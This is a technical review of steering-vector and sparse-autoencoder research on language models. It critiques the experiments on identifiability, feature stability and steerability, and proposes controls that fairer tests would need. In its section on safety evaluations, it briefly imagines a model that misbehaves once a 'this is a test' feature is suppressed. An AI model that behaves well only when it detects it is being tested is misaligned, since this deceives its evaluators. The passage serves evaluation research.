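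Researchers often compute a steering vector as the difference between a model's average activations on texts with and without a concept. If formal texts also tend to be long, and the third coordinate tracks length, the vector for formality might be (1, 0, 5). Later layers would still use only the (1, 0, 0) part, so successful steering is equally good evidence for both vectors.

Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, turn this into a general argument. Let $J$ be the Jacobian, the matrix of rates at which each output logit (a token's score before the network converts scores to probabilities) changes with each coordinate of the activation. A small push $\alpha v$ changes the logits by about $\alpha Jv$. If $Jv_0 = 0$, then

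$$J(v + v_0) = Jv + Jv_0 = Jv$$

and $v + v_0$ has the same effect as $v$. The vectors $v_0$ with this property form the *null space* of $J$. Their proposition states that, within this linear approximation, every steering vector has infinitely many equivalents that are not multiples of it.

The algebra is right, but it needs a null space that contains more than the zero vector, and the paper's stated assumptions don't guarantee one. They require $J$ to have rank at least 1, whereas such a null space requires rank below $d$, the dimension of the activation. A vocabulary has far more tokens than an activation has coordinates, so $J$ can have full rank, and then it maps no nonzero direction to zero. Venkatesh and Kurapath rely on the *effective* rank, which leaves out singular values that are tiny next to the largest. If the effective rank is low, some pushes have very small effects, but those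 effects can still be nonzero.

$J$ also differs between inputs. If the later layers ignore only the third coordinate on one prompt and only the second on another, they ignore no direction on both. An equivalent vector has to lie in the null space for every prompt, and the proof assumes that such vectors exist.

Some networks have directions along which a change to the residual stream never matters. GPT-2, for example, subtracts the average of the coordinates whenever a layer reads the residual stream, so adding the same number to every coordinate has no effect on the output. But that is one direction out of 768, and the Llama and Qwen models that Venkatesh and Kurapath study skip this subtraction.

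The argument still holds in practice if the null space is only approximate, since nobody can distinguish two vectors by their outputs if those outputs differ imperceptibly. A more important limitation is that Venkatesh and Kurapath define equivalence by outputs alone, even though they state the proposition for researchers who can also see the activations at one layer. Those researchers can distinguish (1, 0, 0) from (1, 0, 5) by checking how the activations of formal texts differ from those of informal texts. The argument therefore limits only what we can infer from outputs.

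### The experiments on Llama and Qwen

Venkatesh and Kurapath tested the idea on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, steering five traits at the middle layer: formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness. For each trait they wrote 50 pairs of prompts, with one prompt in each pair calling for more of the trait and the other for less. The steering vector $v$ was the average difference in activations between the two. Classifiers then scored the trait in the generated text from 0 to 1.

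In the main test, they steered with $v$ and with $v + v_\perp$, where $v_\perp$ is a random vector of length 1 at right angles to $v$, and compared the scores on 100 new prompts. They measured the difference with Cohen's $d$, the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation of the scores, and counted anything below 0.2 as equivalent. Over ten random vectors per trait, $d$ averaged 0.12 on Llama and 0.13 on Qwen. The scores under the two vectors also stayed close as the steering strength increased from 0 to 3.

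These differences are about as small as the test could produce, because two independent sets of 100 scores from the *same* steering vector would give an average $d$ of about 0.11 by chance.

A larger test, with 50 random directions for each trait, gave less uniform results. The averages ranged from 0.08 to 0.29, and three of the ten exceeded 0.2 (politeness on Llama and sentiment on both models). An earlier version of the paper, which used word-based scores and three traits, repeated the comparison on four kinds of prompt. $d$ ranged from 0.21 to 0.63, above the 0.2 threshold in every condition, but Venkatesh and Kurapath still described the vectors as largely equivalent.

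They also compared two vectors extracted from the same prompts, the average difference and the first principal component of the activations. The cosine similarity between the vectors ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, but $d$ never exceeded about 0.25. They conclude that behavior does not determine a unique steering direction.

### What a random perturbation tests

How demanding the main test was depends on the length of $v$, which Venkatesh and Kurapath do not give. If $v$ has length $L$, its cosine with $v + v_\perp$ is

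$$\frac{L}{\sqrt{L^2 + 1}}$$

For $L = 1$ this is 0.71, so the perturbed vector is clearly different from $v$. At $L = 10$ it rises to 0.995, and the test compares two nearly identical vectors. Raising $\alpha$ does not help, because it scales both parts equally.

The null space also doesn't explain the result. In the earlier version, Venkatesh and Kurapath estimated that it makes up 20% to 25% of the dimensions, which leaves at least three-quarters of a random vector's squared length able to affect the output. Even that estimate is indirect, because it comes from how activations vary across prompts and not from $J$, and later layers can still respond to a direction in which activations never vary.

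Venkatesh and Kurapath accept that this remaining part may affect the logits substantially. They attribute the similar trait scores to the way a random push scatters its effect across the vocabulary.

That is plausible, but it would also be true if the network represented each trait in only one direction. Suppose the average formality score depends only on how far the activation lies along a single direction $g$. A random unit vector in Llama's 4,096 dimensions typically has a component of only $1/\sqrt{4096} \approx 0.016$ along $g$, so adding it would hardly change the score, and the values of $d$ would be just as small.

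In the same model, we can infer little about a vector's direction from a good trait score. At five times the dose, a unit vector with a cosine of 0.2 to $g$ raises the score as much as $g$ does. Up to 25 such vectors can be mutually orthogonal. Several orthogonal vectors that produce the same behavior may therefore each have a component along the same direction, and need not be separate representations of the concept.

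### Did the steering work at all?

In the comparison of extraction methods, the most striking case is sentiment on Llama, where the two vectors had a cosine of −0.54 but the scores differed by a $d$ of only 0.19. If both vectors have the same length, the second is $-0.54v + 0.84u$, where $u$ is as long as $v$ and orthogonal to it. Under the linear approximation, the $-0.54v$ part should push sentiment the wrong way, so $u$ would have to be 1.83 times as effective as $v$ for the second vector to match $v$ overall.

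This would be an odd coincidence, though it is possible because $u$ is not a random direction. It would be especially odd because the sign of a principal component is arbitrary, so a different run could have returned the opposite vector. A simpler explanation is that neither vector changed sentiment much, in which case any two vectors would have looked equivalent.

The earlier version, titled *On the Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, gives more reason for doubt. Its abstract reports that orthogonal perturbations achieve 95% to 100% of the original steering efficacy. One of its tables has a column that appears to cover the perturbation alone, without $v$, with values from 95.6% to 101.5%. If that reading is right, random directions made the text about as formal, polite and humorous as the steering vectors did.

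More likely, the percentages compare raw scores, and unsteered text scored about the same as steered text. For example, if the formality score is 0.88 for unsteered text, 0.90 for text steered with $v$ and 0.88 for text steered with a random vector, then the random vector's score is 98% of the score for $v$, even though the random vector did not increase formality.

To rule this out, we would need to measure the effect of $v$ against no steering. The current version reports effect sizes only between steered texts. A further difference of 0.13 is negligible if $v$ shifts a trait by a $d$ of 2, but it is more than half the size of the effect if $v$ shifts the trait by only 0.2.

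So the modest theoretical claim holds, that outputs alone do not uniquely determine a vector, but these experiments add little to it. Venkatesh and Kurapath presented the work at an ICLR workshop in 2026, and nobody seems to have published a reply yet.

### Showing that a vector changes behavior

Testing whether steering with $v$ controls a behavior requires an unsteered baseline and a set of random vectors with the same norm as $v$. The claim of control holds if $v$ shifts the behavior clearly more than the random vectors do on prompts that weren't used to compute $v$.

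A report of successful steering should also state how many prompts moved in the intended direction, since an average can hide failures. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* compares vectors computed from seven types of prompt. All seven had the desired effect on average, but the effect varied widely between samples and was often the opposite of what was intended. The vectors often pointed in different directions. Since each still worked on average, this is better evidence than Venkatesh and Kurapath's that different vectors can steer towards the same behavior.

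A steering method that works in one network may not work in another. *Steering off Course* tests three methods on up to 36 models and finds no improvement in many of them.

### Showing that it changes only one concept

Showing that steering is specific requires measuring what else changed. Ostermann and colleagues call a method specific if it alters the target with little spillover into unrelated abilities. Nobody can measure every ability, so the claim that steering changes only C always means that nothing else changed among the things tested. A careful test includes the concepts most likely to be mixed with C, such as politeness when C is formality.

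We also need to compare vectors at strengths that have the same effect on C, because an intervention too weak to do anything would pass every off-target test. We can use random vectors with the same norm as $v$ to measure how much of a side effect comes from the intervention's size rather than its direction.

Some changes caused by steering are part of the concept C. For example, formal English has fewer contractions, so a formality vector that removed contractions would not fail the test. Researchers have to decide beforehand which changes count as part of C. Otherwise, they can explain away any side effect afterwards.

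A steering vector with few side effects can still be only one of many vectors with the same effects. If the later layers ignore the third coordinate, adding (1, 0, 0) or (1, 0, 5) has the same main effect and side effects. Testing on more varied prompts narrows the choice, because a direction that has no effect on one prompt may have one on another.

### Showing that the network represents the concept this way

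The claim that the direction $v$ represents the concept C has two parts. Inputs that contain C must move the activation along $v$, and the later layers must respond to that movement. Steering moves the activation directly, so it tests only whether the later layers respond.

*Causal Abstraction* (2023) describes how steering can succeed along a coordinate that the network doesn't use. Suppose a coordinate is 0 on every possible input, but the later layers would produce French if it were 5. Steering along this coordinate would work perfectly, even though the network never uses it to represent French. An *interchange intervention* replaces part of the activation on one input with the value that the same part takes on another input. Here it would replace 0 with 0, so nothing would change. Success with interchange interventions implies that a researcher can control the network, but the converse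 is false.

An easier precaution is to record how far the activations of ordinary texts lie along $v$, with and without the concept, and keep the steered activations inside that range. This guards against extreme values along $v$ but doesn't guarantee a natural activation, because values that are each normal can still form a combination that no text produces.

Ablation tests whether the network needs what $v$ carries, and it can separate vectors that steering cannot. To ablate $v$, we subtract the activation's component along it:

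$$h - \frac{h \cdot v}{\lVert v \rVert^2}\, v$$

Take the activation (1, 0, −2), and suppose again that the output ignores the third coordinate. Ablating (1, 0, 0) gives (0, 0, −2), which removes the concept from the coordinates the output uses. Ablating (1, 0, 5) gives about (1.35, 0, −0.27), which leaves *more* of the concept than before. Steering only adds $v$, so the third coordinate doesn't affect the output. Ablation also uses $v$ to measure how much of the concept is present before removing it, and the large third coordinate makes that measurement wrong.

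Ablating a direction may have no effect even if the network uses it, because the network may hold the same information elsewhere. If ablation does a lot of damage, that may be because it gives later layers an activation unlike any they normally receive. Replacing the component along the direction with its average, or with its value on another input, makes this less likely.

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* calls for further evidence: that the vector works on other input distributions, that its effect is specific to a restricted subspace, and ideally that interventions on it combine properly with the network's other computations. For example, if one vector is meant to represent language and another topic, setting them to French and law on an English prompt about cookery should give the output that the network would produce if the prompt had asked for French and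 law.

Some concepts will fail these tests if each direction is tested separately. The days of the week form a circle in a plane of Llama's activation space, so replacing the component along one axis of the plane would leave the activation off the circle, between days or at no day. Replacing both coordinates could turn Wednesday into Thursday. This would be evidence that the network represents the day in the plane as a whole, rather than along any single vector in it.

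## Do identifiable or stable features steer better?

If a method recovers concepts up to permutation and scaling, steering with one of its directions should change only one concept. Joshi and colleagues tested this with a method built for the purpose. No theorem guarantees the same for stable features, which may recur only because the same error occurs in every run. The most direct evidence on stability comes from Jedryszek and Crook, who steered with features from two SAEs, one much more stable than the other.

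### Learning from pairs of texts

Joshi and colleagues' *sparse shift autoencoder* (SSAE) learns from the differences between a network's activations on paired texts. One text might describe a pretty pink round matte frame, and the other an ugly grey round metallic one. The appearance, colour and texture change, while the shape and the object stay the same. The pairs don't need labels showing which concepts changed. Subtracting one activation from the other cancels whatever the texts share, so the method only has to account for the concepts that vary within pairs rather than everything the network represents.

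Let $\delta$ hold the changes in the $m$ concepts that vary, and let $a_i$ be the direction of concept $i$ in activation space. The difference between two activations is then $A\delta$, where the columns of $A$ are the directions $a_i$. A linear encoder turns this difference into a code with $m$ entries, and a linear decoder rebuilds it. Training minimises the reconstruction error while keeping the average number of non-zero code entries below a limit. (In practice it limits the average absolute size of the entries, which is easier to optimise.)

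The recovery theorem makes four assumptions:

1. Activations are a linear function of the concepts.
2. The directions of the varying concepts are linearly independent, so there are at most as many as the activation has coordinates.
3. The changes span all $m$ dimensions.
4. The pairs are diverse. For each concept, the pairs that leave it unchanged must between them change every other concept. When several concepts change together, the sizes of the changes must also vary continuously.

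Correlated concepts are allowed, and every pair may even change all the concepts but one.

### From a linear mixture to single concepts

Without the sparsity limit, any perfect solution has a decoder of the form $AL$ and a code $L^{-1}\delta$, for some invertible matrix $L$. Steering with column $k$ of that decoder adds

$$\sum_j L_{jk}\, a_j$$

which may change every concept at once. To undo the mixing, a researcher would need pairs known to differ in a single concept.

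A sparsity limit removes the mixing. Suppose a third of the pairs change only gender, a third change only language, and a third change both. The correct code has (1 + 1 + 2)/3 = 4/3 non-zero entries on average. If the second entry instead records the sum of the two changes, the counts are 2, 1 and 2, and their average of 5/3 exceeds the limit.

The general proof, which Joshi and colleagues take from earlier work, compares these counts for any mixture:

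1. Because $L^{-1}$ is invertible, we can assign each concept its own code entry that depends on it.
2. That entry is non-zero whenever the concept changes, because continuously varying changes almost never cancel exactly. Mixing can therefore add non-zero entries but not remove any.
3. To stay within the limit, the entry must be zero whenever its concept is unchanged. Every other concept changes in some of those pairs, so the entry can't depend on any of them.

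Each decoder column is therefore $\lambda a_i$ for a single concept $i$. If $c$ is the full list of a text's concept values and $z$ its activation, adding the column gives

$$z + \lambda a_i = A(c + \lambda e_i)$$

where $A$ now covers all concepts and $e_i$ is 1 for concept $i$ and 0 elsewhere. This is the activation of a text that differs only in that concept. The theorem doesn't determine $\lambda$, not even its sign, so users have to find the right dose, and the name of the concept, by trying the vector and reading the output.

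The guarantee fails if two concepts always change together, just as sparsity can't separate dictionary features that always occur together. For example, if every pair that goes from English to French also goes from casual to formal, a steering vector for French may also make the text formal, no matter how many such pairs we collect.

All-or-nothing concepts can cause the same failure. Suppose gender and language always change by exactly 1, and a code records the gender change and the language change *minus* the gender change. It has 2 non-zero entries when only gender changes, 1 when only language changes, and 1 when both change. That averages 4/3, the same as the correct code, but its first decoder column changes gender and language together. Joshi and colleagues say that changes with only finitely many values violate their fourth assumption, yet their own word pairs are contrasts of this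 kind. Their training procedure may still find the correct code, because it limits the absolute sizes of the code's entries and fixes the lengths of the decoder columns. In this example, that favors the correct code if the two directions are orthogonal.

### How well the vectors worked

Joshi and colleagues trained SSAEs on the last layer of Gemma 2 2B and Pythia-70M. They used four small sets of word pairs and four established data sets, and scored each method by the average correlation between its code and the known labels after one-to-one matching. A linear probe, which is a classifier trained on the labels, served as a supervised comparison. The scores on Gemma were:

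| Data | SSAE | Gemma Scope SAE | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Gender | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| Gender and language | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| English to French or German | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.77 |
| TruthfulQA (true and false answers) | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Sycophancy | 0.71 | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| Refusal | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.90 |
| Bias in Bios (gender and profession) | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.97 |

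The SSAE beats the Gemma Scope SAE everywhere, but its lead is large only for the two correlated language changes. On Pythia, even that lead nearly disappears (0.71 against 0.70 for a public SAE), and the public SAE does better on sycophancy (0.49 against 0.43). The probe scores highest on all four established data sets, so the SSAE is most useful when labels are unavailable.

The language, gender and TruthfulQA data sets don't test the theorem's main step, because only one concept varies in each. A linear map of one number is just a rescaling, so sparsity has nothing to separate.

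To measure steering, Joshi and colleagues compared each decoder column with the activation difference in new pairs that differed in one concept. Methods with better recovery scores generally had higher cosine similarities. A French vector learned from words for occupations also matched the difference for words for household objects, while the SAEs did no better than simple baselines on those words. These comparisons use only activations, so they test whether a vector matches the network's own change but not how it affects the output.

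To test the effect on output, the team added the gender direction while Gemma continued prompts about male-dominated professions. Female pronouns became dominant at a lower steering strength than with the Gemma Scope direction. The team counted only pronouns, so the test is evidence that the direction controls pronoun gender but gives little evidence about whether it affects anything else.

One result goes against the prediction. When Joshi and colleagues gave the code more entries than there were varying concepts, steering became more accurate even though the recovery score fell substantially. A larger code has more columns to choose from, so the best column for a given concept may be better even if the code as a whole is worse. Their main language-model experiments also used oversized codes, which the theorem doesn't cover.

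### A weight penalty that makes features recur

Jedryszek and Crook trained TopK SAEs on layer 3 of Pythia-70M with and without an L2 penalty on the squared size of the SAE's weights. Because they fixed the length of the atoms, the penalty effectively acted only on the encoder. Across three seeds, it raised the share of live features that pass the strict matching rule from under 2% to about 35%.

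The SAEs without the penalty were unusually unstable. Their live features had an average best cosine of at most 0.32 between seeds, whereas Lim and colleagues measured 0.79 for ordinary TopK SAEs on layer 3 of Pythia-70M. Even the penalised SAEs reached only about 0.7. Lim and colleagues used a dictionary half the size and kept the data order fixed, which may explain part of the gap. But the penalty may also have compensated for a problem that better training settings would have prevented.

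With 40 active atoms per input, the penalty also reduced the number of live features from 16,384 to 1,699. The number of shared features still rose, from at most about 330 (2% of 16,384) to roughly 600 (35% of 1,699), so the penalty did more than remove features that didn't recur. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that much of the benefit comes from reaching a suitable dictionary size. Training an unpenalised SAE with about 1,700 atoms would test this, but they left that for later work.

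For the steering test, they sampled 300 live features from each SAE and had a language model describe them. They added five times each atom to the activations while the network continued three prompts. GPT-5.1 then compared the steered and unsteered texts on a scale from 1 to 5, where 3 meant that both were equally related to the description. A score of 4 or more counted as a success:

| | Without penalty | With penalty |
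|---|---|---|
| Features sampled | 300 | 300 |
| Features with a valid description | 300 | 185 |
| Successes among described features | 57 of 900 (6.3%) | 72 of 555 (13.0%) |
| Successes if undescribed features count as failures | 57 of 900 (6.3%) | 72 of 900 (8.0%) |

The reported doubling leaves out the 115 penalised features that had no valid description. If we count them as failures, the difference shrinks to 1.7 percentage points, which a simple test can't distinguish from chance ($p \approx 0.17$). The 13.0% figure is relevant to someone who would steer only with described features, but the 8.0% figure is better for judging whether the penalty makes a typical live feature more useful for steering. Both comparisons overstate the certainty because they treat three prompts for the same feature as independent.

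Both success rates are also low enough to need a control. The network sampled its text at random, so two unsteered continuations would also differ, and the judge might sometimes rate one of them 4 or higher. Steering with random vectors would show how often that happens.

The atoms that survive pruning must themselves steer better, either because the penalty changed their directions or because it kept the more effective ones. Jedryszek and Crook think the improvement comes from removing redundant directions that would interfere with steering, but they steer by adding a single atom, so deleting other atoms can't change the effect.

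The penalty also raised the rank correlation between how well a description predicts a feature's activity and how well the feature steers, from 0.06 to 0.14. Even the higher value accounts for only about 2% of the variance in the ranks.

The experiment's main limitation is that it compares one SAE with another, not shared features with unshared ones. If 35% of features are shared across seeds, about 105 of the 300 penalised features should be. Jedryszek and Crook published their SAEs and results, so someone could check whether the shared features steer better than the rest.

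### Crowded neighbourhoods and split features

Other properties of a feature may predict its steerability better than stability does. In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) measured how crowded a feature's surroundings are using *neighbour density*, the average cosine between an atom and its 50 nearest neighbours in the dictionary. For features related to refusal, they compared neighbour density with the smallest steering strength that raised a model's refusal rate by 10 percentage points.

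Features in crowded regions generally needed smaller doses. The rank correlation between density and dose was −0.55 at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, −0.29 at layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B, and about −0.2 at two layers of Llama 3.1 8B. On Qwen3-8B, however, features in crowded regions were more likely to miss the target at every strength tested, and density had no predictive value among the features that reached it. Density can help rank features before any steering, but it could not predict the dose itself.

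Khan and colleagues suggest that pushing along a crowded atom also activates its neighbours, which may promote refusal too. But the neighbours are entries in the SAE's dictionary and needn't be units in the network. A crowded atom and its neighbours may just lie closer to the direction that controls refusal. Comparing atoms with equal cosines to that direction would help separate the two explanations.

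The result complicates the case for identifiable features, because sparse coding theory favors well-separated atoms, but the atoms with close neighbours were often the easiest to steer with. This may be because they push several related concepts at once. Khan and colleagues left side effects for later work, so we can't tell whether the atoms that need a smaller dose are also less specific.

If an SAE splits one concept into several features, steering with only one of them may use only part of the concept. Liu, Wang and Zou (2026), in *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, tried to recombine these features. Earlier methods score each feature by, for instance, how much its activity differs between desired and undesired texts, and steer with the highest-scoring ones. Liu and colleagues keep the top features but fill some of the remaining places with the nearest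 neighbours of those features, weighted by cosine similarity.

On Gemma 2 2B and Llama 2 7B, this improved results for all 24 combinations of model, task and scoring method, but the median gain was only about 1.2 percentage points. The largest was 4.5 (from 80.8% to 85.3% on making text less toxic). In a separate test, filling the same places with random features from the candidate pool gave worse results than the original selection, so similarity to the top features seems to matter. However, some neighbours had little to do with each other. For example, one neighbour of a feature for medical test results was a feature for punctuation marks.

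These gains fit the view that a group of atoms can be a better unit than any single atom. Testing this properly would require retraining the SAE and checking whether the corresponding group has the same effect when its individual atoms have changed.

A recurring SAE feature may also not be the best steering vector. Ostermann and colleagues cite an evaluation in which SAEs steered less well than the average difference in activations between contrasting texts, or than vectors optimised for the task. However, Liu and colleagues found that combinations of many SAE features beat the average difference on all three tasks with Llama 2 7B. The method of selecting features may therefore matter as much as the SAE.

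### What this means for safety evaluations

According to Khan and colleagues, researchers increasingly use feature steering on safety-relevant behaviors, such as refusal, bias and truthfulness. How much seed stability matters for this work depends on the result. Suppose an evaluator suppresses a feature described as "this is a test" and the model starts to misbehave. If random vectors of the same size don't have this effect, the evaluator has found a real way to produce the behavior, whether or not another SAE would contain the same feature.

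If the model keeps behaving well, the seed matters much more, because the dictionary may have lacked the right feature or split it among several atoms. An SAE trained with another seed might have provided a vector that worked. An evaluator who wants to take reassurance from such a result should repeat the test with several retrained SAEs and with vectors computed directly from contrasting texts.

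### The experiment still missing

Nobody seems to have directly compared steering with stable and unstable features from the same SAEs in published work. Gerasimov and colleagues found that removing unstable features does little damage, but this doesn't show how well they steer. Removal takes away only as much of a feature as the text activated, whereas in steering the researcher chooses the strength.

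A fair comparison could work as follows:

1. Train at least 20 SAEs on one network, with different starting weights and shuffled data, and estimate how often each feature of one SAE reappears in the others.
2. Pair each stable feature with an unstable one that fires equally often and about as strongly. Stable features tend to fire more often, so without pairing the test would partly compare common features with rare ones.
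3. Match the kind of description too. A judge who looks for a topic in the steered text would miss the effect of the many unstable features that respond to spelling. Measuring the probabilities of the tokens that a feature should promote would be more sensitive.
4. Steer with vectors of equal length at several strengths, and include random vectors of the same length. Compare side effects at strengths that change the target equally.

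The judges shouldn't know which features are stable. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 6.3% and 13.0%, the experiment would need about 300 features in each group, with one prompt per feature. Detecting a difference between 6.3% and 8.0% would take about 3,700 in each group. Gerasimov and colleagues' main SAE had only about 1,600 unstable features, so detecting the smaller difference would require features from several runs.

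Researchers could use the same SAEs to test whether steering results carry over between runs. For a stable feature, they would steer with the feature and with its match from another SAE, then compare the effects on the output. For an unstable one, they could find a small group of atoms in the other SAE that fires on the same inputs, then steer with whichever combination of those atoms is closest to the original direction. If the combination works and no single atom does, the second SAE still represents the concept but divides it differently among its atoms.
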